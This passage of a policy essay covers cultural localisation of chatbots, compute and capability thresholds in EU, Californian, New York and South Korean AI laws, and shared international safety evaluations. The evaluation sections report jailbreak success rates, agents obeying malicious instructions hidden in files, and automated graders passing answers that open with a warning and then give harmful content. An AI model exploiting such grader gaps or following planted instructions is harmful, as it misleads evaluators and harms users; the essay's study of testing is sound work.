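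*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) instead asked people what they wanted from a chatbot. It recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries, including representative samples of the British and American populations. They held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The models ranked differently depending on which group of participants the researchers counted. The models are now old and everyone wrote in English, so PRISM cannot show what most Indonesians want today. But it measures how people react to a chatbot's actual answers, which matters more than how the chatbot fills in a questionnaire.

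The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that an unadapted model is culturally neutral, but not for a government or company to certify that a model "has Estonian values".

### The country, the user or one default for everyone

The case for national defaults is that people in a country share laws, institutions and many customs. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework that fits this view. Universal values constrain national and industry values, which in turn constrain those of organisations. The framework leaves out the values of individuals, which is also the main weakness of national defaults.

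Suppose countries A and B have equal populations. In A, 80 percent of people want advice about marriage to start from the family's wishes, and 20 percent want it to start from the couple's. In B, 30 percent want it to start from the family's wishes, and 70 percent from the couple's. The best single default for both countries would be to start from the family's wishes, which would suit 55 percent of users. Using the majority's preference in each country as its default would suit 75 percent. A chatbot that guessed each user's preference correctly nine times out of ten would suit 90 percent.

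Adapting to the user therefore looks best, but guessing users' preferences has risks. To guess well, a chatbot has to infer people's religion or politics from their past conversations, and a government might demand that record. It may also rely on stereotypes, such as by assuming from a user's name that she wants a religious wedding. Mowshowitz notes that, under the October 2026 Spec, the model should not overgeneralise from information about a user. It is safer for users to state their preferences, although many will never do so.

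Adapting to the user must not change the facts either. Someone who distrusts vaccines can reasonably ask for a patient tone, but not for a different account of the side effects.

A single global default is easy to inspect, and any one government would find it hard to control. If an answer about an election is the same in Nairobi and Oslo, a journalist in either city can check it. But the survey evidence suggests that the default would lean Western, and that people elsewhere would have to keep correcting it.

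The best arrangement probably combines national defaults, user choice and universal rules. National defaults make sense for school syllabuses, emergency numbers and the law, where the right answer depends on the country. On religion, family and politics, a national default is tolerable only if each user can easily change it. In the example, the quarter of users whom the defaults do not suit could then get the advice they want with a single sentence. Facts and safeguards against severe harm should be the same everywhere.

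### Minorities and the company's right to refuse

The ability to change a default matters most to minorities, because a state doesn't speak for them on every subject. Estonia's elected government can decide what its schools teach, but not what a Russian-speaking student believes. The governments of Kazakhstan and the UAE have an even weaker claim to speak for their citizens, who cannot realistically vote them out. Both countries belong to OpenAI's education programme, even though OpenAI launched its country partnerships as an alternative to authoritarian AI.

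Notices help minorities only a little. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. The message is honest, but a gay teenager who receives it still doesn't get an answer, and may worry about who else can see the question.

OpenAI's right to draw these lines is open to question. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve them. OpenAI invites public comments, but Estonian students and Emirati citizens have no vote. The company is wary of this role, and explains that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it also makes a moral judgement whenever it decides which government requests to refuse.

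A company cannot avoid that judgement by doing whatever a government asks, because building a chatbot that stays silent on a subject makes the company a participant in censorship. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights even when a state does not, and look for ways to honour them when local law conflicts. If a company refuses, the government still has plenty of power, since it can fine-tune an open-weight model instead.

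OpenAI could do more harm by quietly agreeing to a government's demands than by refusing them. Its limits on localisation would be easier to defend if it based them on treaty provisions that governments negotiated, such as Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, rather than on its own view of a good society. It could also publish the instructions and document collections behind each national version and let outside researchers compare that version with the global one.

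## Thresholds in the EU, California, New York and South Korea

OpenAI's red lines cover every model the company deploys, but laws on severe risks mostly cover only models trained with a great deal of computation. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California, New York and South Korea. Each law also has other conditions, which can matter more than the threshold.

### Who has to comply

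In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls under the four duties on severe risks, unless its provider persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. The AI Office can also designate smaller models, using criteria in an annex to the AI Act such as test results and number of users. CSIS notes that lighter duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 FLOP. Coverage does not depend on the provider's revenue.

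California's SB 53 sets two tiers of developer. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". By the day of release, a frontier developer must publish a few basic facts about the model, such as the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a large developer mainly has to explain what it does. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer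 transparency for large AI models* (2025).

New York nearly copied California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 10^26 and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its framework requirement is slightly stricter, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, though few large developers will want to avoid the state.

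South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. According to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), the frontier duties apply only to a model that used at least 10^26 FLOP in training, embodies the most advanced technology, and poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. (BSA is a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.) Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose any fines for the first year.

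### Two invented models

Suppose a firm with $2 billion in revenue trains a model called Heron with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains one called Wren with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Law | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| EU | All four duties on severe risks | All four duties on severe risks |
| California | No duties for this model | Basic facts and incident reports, but no safety framework |
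| New York, from January 2027 | No duties for this model | Basic facts and incident reports, but no safety framework |
| South Korea | No frontier duties | All frontier duties, if Wren also meets the other two conditions |

California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though they acknowledged in the act that such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too. But Wren's developer is at the frontier, and its revenue is a poor guide to what it can afford. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, training Wren takes about 140 million chip-hours and costs about $280 million. A company that spends nearly three times its yearly revenue on one training run has wealthy investors and could also pay for a safety framework. The law counts the revenue of a parent company that controls the start-up, but not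 that of investors with a minority stake.

Heron's developer might still be a frontier developer if it has trained another model above 10^26 FLOP, and it would then need a safety framework. But the framework and the release reports have to cover only its "frontier models", so the law still wouldn't cover Heron. A company could therefore be fully regulated in California and have no legal duty to assess its most dangerous model when releasing it.

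### Counting later training

Developers first train a model on a huge body of data and then improve it with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. All four laws count the computation used in at least some of this later work. California and New York add the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run. The EU's act also mentions computation spent on generating artificial training data. South Korea's draft rules of August 2026 are the broadest and count "any training-related computation", including the preparation of data, although a developer may leave out work that made no substantial contribution to the model's abilities. BSA complains that "substantial" has not been defined.

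Heron would therefore become a frontier model in California if its developer used another 5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. This could happen months after the first release, so developers near the threshold have to keep a running total of training compute.

The laws differ more when a second company does the later training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, for the same total of 1.1 × 10^26.

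- In the EU, the first company is covered because its model was already above 10^25. The second is probably not, because the Commission's guidelines generally make a modifier responsible only if it uses more than a third of the original computation.
- In South Korea, the first company is not covered, but the second takes on all the frontier duties if its change was substantial and the model meets the other two conditions. According to Eichen, fine-tuning that changes a model's risk profile can be enough.
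- In California, probably neither company is covered. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computation on the model, and neither company did so alone. A court might instead count the original run towards the second company's total.

BSA objects that the Korean rule puts the whole burden on the second company, which knows least about how the model was developed. That company may never have seen the training data or the original test results. BSA would limit that company's duties to the risks created by its own changes. This is fair to the second company but leaves nobody responsible for the original model. The EU avoids much of the problem by having a lower threshold.

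### Why compute is a weak proxy

Legislators have practical reasons for using compute as a first filter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Large training runs also need many specialised chips from a few suppliers, so outsiders can detect them. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but can only guess what the model will be able to do. California's Department of Technology must consider these advantages when it reviews the law's definitions each year.

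None of this determines a specific threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements with thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest but a tenth of California's threshold.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. CSIS cites counts from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation developers use. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's threshold covers about eighteen models and California's covers three, from two companies.

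Epoch's three models are not clearly the most dangerous ones. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. CSIS reports that this led the White House to consider government review of such models before release. Mythos was not among Epoch's three, either because it used less computation or because Epoch had no good estimate for it. If it used less, it falls below the threshold that California, New York and South Korea use to identify frontier models.

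A model can be more dangerous than you would expect from its training compute, mainly because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027, and in 2028 the computation needed would fall below the EU's threshold too. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. California's department makes recommendations once a year, and the legislature then has to act on them.

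Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model gains abilities that took far more computation to produce than its own training used. An earlier version of New York's act explicitly covered distilled models, but the final version does not. A model can also do better on hard problems by using more computation on each answer, which doesn't count toward the training total.

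Specialised models may fall outside these laws altogether. In California, a foundation model must be trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a model trained only on viral genomes does not qualify, whatever its size. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, sensibly set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the four laws has an equivalent threshold.

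These weaknesses matter less if compute is only one of several ways for a model to come under the law. The EU applies its duties to any model that exceeds the compute threshold or that the AI Office designates. South Korea requires a model to meet two other conditions as well as the compute threshold, and California's heavier duties apply only when both compute and revenue thresholds are met. Each added condition can only remove models from the law's scope. The EU's design is better for catching dangerous small models, though the AI Office can designate a model only if it learns what the model can do.

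GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, argues for a shared international band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, paired with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Rival governments might accept the proposal more easily because its scope is narrow. But because a model must meet both conditions, the proposal would miss a very capable model trained with less computation.

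Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed applying the law to developers that spend very large sums on AI research. Such a law would cover every model from those developers, including Heron if its developer spent enough. It could miss a small company that copied a large one's methods cheaply, so it would still need to include a power to designate such companies.

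A lower threshold costs money because it forces some companies to test harmless models. If full testing costs $3 million per model, testing the fifteen or so models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would cost about $45 million. For a disaster that would do $1 billion in damage, the tests pay for themselves only if they cut its probability by at least 4.5 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. For a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, a reduction of about one in 220,000 is enough. For risks that large, it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept many unnecessary tests.

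### Dangerous-capability thresholds

Companies must look for dangerous capabilities in models that exceed a compute threshold. If they find any, dangerous-capability thresholds determine what they do next. The most detailed capability thresholds are in the companies' own safety frameworks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

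| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to make a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or does the whole job without people |
| Cyberattacks | Removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
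| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks describe a harm fairly directly. A model that writes good training code doesn't hurt anyone by itself, so the threshold for AI research serves as an early warning that the company's next models could cross the other thresholds faster than its safety staff can prepare for them. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention automated research, so a developer there would have to cover it as part of another risk, such as a model escaping control.

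Companies also define their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set one of its AI research thresholds at the point where a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. A model might well cross OpenAI's "High" level while remaining far short of Google's threshold. Both definitions depend on how good each company's own researchers are, so a regulator cannot easily use them to compare two models.

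A company can check a capability threshold only once it has a model to test, and may have to check again after release if users find better ways to use the model. The tests are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering exam questions about viruses is much easier than guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. Righetti therefore recommends starting from a result that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial with novices, and designing practical tests that approximate it. However, failing a test does not show that a model is probably safe unless the testers tried hard to bring out its abilities.

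CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A capability threshold has little value if a company never tests whether its models have crossed it, so the compute trigger is still useful for forcing companies to test.

### What counts as severe harm

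New York shares California's definition of a catastrophic risk, with its limits of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
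- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude more than the numbers do. If a criminal gang closely directs a model in an attack on a power grid and 60 hospital patients die, the cyberattack has human oversight and does not seem to qualify. If a chatbot encourages 60 people to kill themselves in separate conversations over a year, the harm does not come from a single incident. It matters much less whether the number is 50 or 100, as in earlier bills. Nobody can predict whether a pathogen would kill 60 people or 90, so a developer would assess the same risks under either number.

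The EU's act sets no such number and defines a systemic risk as one that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, including through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is clearly wider than the American definitions, and the EU's code of practice also covers large-scale manipulation. CSIS makes the gap look larger than it is by comparing the American definitions with the EU's list of "serious incidents", which includes a single death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. That list covers what a developer must report afterwards, while the American definitions cover which risks it must look for in advance.

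South Korea resembles the American states in its compute threshold and the EU in its concern for fundamental rights. BSA finds the reference to fundamental rights too vague, because the rights in the Korean constitution include privacy, property, freedom of occupation and the protection of honour. Developers need to know which violations are serious enough to qualify, and a list of examples would help. But violations of rights are harder to count than deaths, and a definition that included only countable harms would leave out mass surveillance.

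The four tests for national rules suggest treating parts of these lists differently. Biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control can harm people anywhere, so they belong in a common floor. Discrimination by a model that screens job applicants in Lyon mostly harms people in France, and the EU can regulate it without California's agreement. Large-scale manipulation is harder to place because a government may want to protect its own voters from it, but a company can run the campaign from abroad. The EU's wider list is compatible with a common floor as long as the extra duties don't distract developers from the shared risks.

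### How much risk to accept

Thresholds, like content rules, partly express values, because every threshold includes a decision about how much risk to accept. No experiment can show that a model which helps one novice in twenty is too dangerous and one which helps one in fifty is not. A society that badly needs new medicines may reasonably accept more risk than one that already has good hospitals. If Germany may decide what its chatbots say about the Holocaust, it is not clear why it may not also set its own thresholds.

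The objection that thresholds involve value judgments is correct, but a threshold combines three questions that can have different answers: what the model does, how much of that a society will accept, and who is harmed if something goes wrong.

Suppose an institute recruits 200 novices and gives half of them access to a model. Six of the 100 with the model complete a safe simulation of a dangerous laboratory task, compared with two of the 100 without it. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1 to 9, so the results are compatible with no help at all and with a large increase in danger. Officials in Tokyo and Ottawa can accept these figures and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold if one group requires proof of danger and the other requires proof of safety.

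Values can enter the measurement as well. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must decide how much evidence they need to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection and pointed out that reporting a probability means accepting that it is correct.

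Rudner's point is sound, but Jeffrey's advice is still useful. If the institute reports only that the model is "below the threshold", it has decided for every government how much risk is acceptable. If it reports the success rates, the uncertainty and how hard it tried to make the model help, governments with different attitudes to risk can all use the results. Some value judgements remain, such as which task to test, but they are smaller and other researchers can examine them.

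The third question limits how freely a country may answer the second. Suppose a country of 50 million people allows a risky model, and an engineered disease would kill the same share of people in every country. Since the world has about 8.2 billion people, the country would suffer only 0.6 percent of the deaths. If it received all the benefits and counted only its own losses, it would accept a risk 164 times as high as it would if it counted everyone's. For the United States, with about 340 million people, the factor is 24. A government with ordinary values could therefore choose a dangerous threshold just by ignoring the harm to foreigners.

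When Germans decide what chatbots in Germany may say about the Holocaust, they mostly live with the consequences themselves. But a country that accepts a higher risk of a pandemic also accepts it for people in other countries who never agreed to it, and it can't justify that to them by saying that its own society tolerates more risk. That justification can work for a model whose failures would affect only that country, such as one that manages its railway signals.

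Someone still has to choose the common level, and the choice will not be neutral. A strict limit on models with knowledge of viruses could also harm people abroad by delaying a vaccine for a disease that kills mainly in poor countries. Those countries would share the risks of a lax threshold and the harms of a strict one, yet CSIS finds the Global South conspicuously absent from the processes that produced the current rules. Their absence is a reason to distrust the levels that American states and the EU have chosen, but it is not a reason to do without a common level.

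## Shared and national evaluations of AI models

A common limit on dangerous capabilities is of little use if tests in Singapore and Ottawa give different results for the same model. Government institutes have therefore tested some models together to see where their results differ and why. They did this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025.

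### Three joint exercises

The first exercise, in November 2024, was a small pilot. According to Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, the pilot tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B on three public sets of questions. It showed that testing in several languages was possible, but also that the institutes had to align their methods first.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran the tests, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third language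 model graded the answers, and people at the participating institutes then graded them too.

Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 percent. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English. The gap was larger in jailbreaking tests that Japan's institute ran itself, where attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. This weakness also matters outside Japan, because attackers in other countries can translate their requests into Japanese.

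The automated grader was too lenient. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, people judged 111 of the two models' 800 answers unacceptable. The grader rejected only 52 of those, so a country that relied on it would have missed more than half of the failures. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. Across languages, its most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

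The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two strands. In the strand that Singapore led, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. To pass, an agent had to refuse a fraudulent request, ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or finish a harmless task without leaking anything sensitive. The larger model passed about 46 percent of the time and the smaller one about 23 percent. Two automated graders disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

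A pass did not always mean that a model was safe. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian testers suspected that this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The testers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as the models' command of the language improves.

Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the other strand, testing two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles under different settings. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reviewed the network's publications in November 2026 and found no later exercise (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The models in all three exercises are now old, so the results are mainly useful for what they show about testing.

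### What has to match

In the hacking tests, the choice of task affected the results most. One model solved about 68 percent of the puzzles in one of two public collections and about 11 percent in the other. If Britain used the first collection and Australia the second, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The test environment also has to match and work properly. One puzzle referred to "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of a fault in the environment appeared in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's. The agents could often have worked around these faults, but the scores may still understate the agents' abilities.

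When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents mostly found another way to run them, and success rates fell only slightly. But on one collection of tasks, one model processed 120 times as much text as it had with the tool. An institute with a small computing budget might have stopped that model early and recorded a failure.

Testers also have to put similar effort into drawing out a model's abilities. One model's average score fell by about 39 percent when testers raised its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15. Doubling the amount of text each model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), barely helped either one, though Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might make better use of the increase.

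Scores also depend on the number of attempts and how an institute counts them. In one collection of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt. An institute that averages ten attempts will report a score of about 30 percent, while one that counts any success in ten will usually report the puzzle as solved, because the chance of at least one success is 97 percent. Neither institute is wrong. The average is more relevant if a failed attempt would get an attacker caught, and counting any success is more relevant if he can try as often as he likes.

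Finally, testers need to agree on what counts as a pass. In the second exercise, a French grader thought an answer about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while an English grader thought a similar answer was not. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another on several answers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they looked again. But Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in the answers rather than to the graders.

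### What has to be local

Translating a prompt can change what it tests. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds innocent. A model that refused in English and complied in Malay was therefore not necessarily less safe in Malay. The Farsi prompts used formal language, although many Iranians would write to a chatbot much more casually.

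References to places and products need adapting too. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, some of which mentioned M-Pesa, the mobile payment service that most Kenyans use. The Hindi version replaced it with Airtel Money. The deception has to stay the same, for instance a fake message from the victim's payment company.

Local law can change which answer is correct. One prompt involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's testers, who judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. In France it lasts until the end of 2035, so a model that prints the whole poem may infringe copyright there but not in Canada.

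Norms of politeness also vary. In Farsi, models often gave reasons before refusing a request, perhaps because a blunt refusal would seem rude. The automated grader missed refusals that did not come at the start of a response. What counts as offensive varies even more from place to place. One prompt from a Japanese collection asked whether a named pupil was Ainu, an indigenous people long discriminated against in Japan. A tester in Hyderabad may see nothing sensitive in this question and would learn more by asking about a pupil's caste.

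Testing requires local knowledge even for rules that should be the same everywhere, such as a ban on helping anyone make a pathogen. Governments need Telugu speakers to find out whether a model's safeguards work in Telugu. The speakers should adapt the wording of the test questions and judge what the answers mean, but the amount of help that counts as a failure should be the same in every language.

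### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The joint exercises hid which model had which score. National evaluations usually name the model, and they can be awkward when the model comes from a rival country. On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that CAISI compared them with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

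NIST found DeepSeek's models much less secure than the American models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

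CAISI also measured agreement with what it called Chinese Communist Party narratives. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 at 5 percent of answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese.

Brazilian officials deciding which of these results to accept would have good reason to accept the security result provisionally. Brazil, like the United States, does not want its companies' software to obey criminals, and a Brazilian laboratory can repeat the test because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters. The laboratory should try other jailbreaking techniques, because American developers may have trained their models to resist the common one. It should also check whether the American models ran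 behind their companies' filters while DeepSeek's ran without any. Accounting for either possibility could narrow the gap between the models, but the 94 percent figure would still not be reassuring.

The political result is harder to use. Part of it is factual, since a claim that the army killed nobody in Beijing in June 1989 is false in every country. It also agrees with other research on how Chinese models treat political subjects. But CAISI looked only for Chinese narratives, so a model that repeated the American government's 2003 claims about Iraq's weapons could get a perfect score. Brazil can accept that DeepSeek's models repeat official Chinese claims more often than American models do, without concluding that the American models are politically neutral. To test whether they are, it would need questions about the United States, China and Brazil, written by people who disagree about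 all three.

How much the political result matters also depends on how the model is used. It matters a lot for a history tutor and very little for a program that schedules hospital appointments, whereas obeying malicious instructions is dangerous in both. CAISI would do better to publish the two results separately, because readers who suspect a political motive behind one may dismiss the other. However, its later evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking still reported a "CCP alignment score" alongside scores for hacking, programming and mathematics.

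Brazil has some reason to be suspicious of CAISI. According to NIST, one of CAISI's official tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". But CAISI has also published findings that favour a Chinese developer, Z.ai. It judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, and that it resisted jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models. This praise for a rival makes the assessment's criticisms easier to believe, including the finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

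### Access before release

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models after DeepSeek had released them for anyone to download. To test a model before its release, a government needs either the developer's agreement or a law that requires the developer to give access.

The United States relies on agreement with developers. A June 2026 executive order directs officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks inform that decision. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause clarifying that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. CAISI's own voluntary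 agreements with developers are broader and also cover biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The EU relies on a law, the AI Act, which requires providers to evaluate their models. The code of practice normally also calls for tests by qualified outside assessors. A company may skip the outside assessment if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified assessors and found none. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a company that refuses access. It does not routinely test every model before release.

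| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | No | Yes |
| Who tests before release? | The government, if the developer agrees | The developer and usually outside assessors |
| Which severe risks? | Cyberattacks under the order, and weapons too under CAISI's agreements | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation |
| Who gets the results? | The US government | The EU AI Office |

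Each system has an advantage the other lacks. American officials can use secret intelligence about real attackers, and developers cannot train their models on classified questions. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days or none. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) also notes that the order contains no specifics on safety testing. The European duties apply whether or not a company wants to test, but the company chooses its outside assessors and usually pays them, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient.

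Neither system gives Kenya or Brazil a right to see the results, even though people there will use the same models. If the American tests stay classified, foreign governments will have to trust the conclusion without being able to judge how good the tests are.

### Accepting another country's tests

Countries can share results through mutual recognition. American and European regulators already accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each side still decides which drugs to approve. Similarly, Kenya could accept Singapore's measurement of how much a model helps a novice and then apply its own threshold, provided that the threshold is at least as strict as any common minimum.

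Kenya would first need to know that Singapore's testers are competent and free to report what they find. Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator must be able to run and repeat tests, sustain its programme, and publish without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies the computers. Taking part in a joint exercise does little to show that a country meets this standard. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote tasks and graded answers, but Adan and colleagues found no record of its running a model in any exercise, and the same was true of Canada, a rich country. Recognition could easily become one-sided, with a few rich countries testing and everyone else accepting the results.

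Institutes could show their competence by testing a reference model that others have already measured, as medical laboratories do with samples of known composition. The comparison would need enough tasks to distinguish real differences from chance. If two institutes each drew 156 tasks of the same difficulty and the model passed about half of them, their pass rates would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A gap of 5 points would be almost no evidence that one institute was better than the other.

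Testers also have to disclose their methods. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) advises them to state the purpose of a test, the exact version and settings of the model, the data and scoring, and the uncertainty in the results. The network gave independent evaluators related advice in its first guidance document of July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). Such practices are still new. When NIST published its own draft guidance for comment in early 2026, it noted that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

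Full disclosure would be dangerous, however, because a good test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge. ISED therefore advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that secrecy has to protect both the developer and the evaluator. A developer does not want a foreign institute to leak its model, and the institute does not want the developer to see the questions and train the model to pass. Existing methods protect the evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

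The problem is worse between governments. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with other members of the network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. This would protect secrets but leave other members unable to check some results. The institutes could partly remedy this by letting a foreign specialist watch the test and inspect the questions on site without taking a copy.

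Recognition of a foreign test result should also expire. A result applies to one version of a model with particular tools and safeguards, and any of these can change within weeks. People also discover new jailbreaks for unchanged models. UK AISI considers repeat evaluations essential for tracking both capabilities and safeguards. A country that accepts a foreign test therefore needs to hear about later tests, particularly any that contradict the first.

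### The case for testing twice

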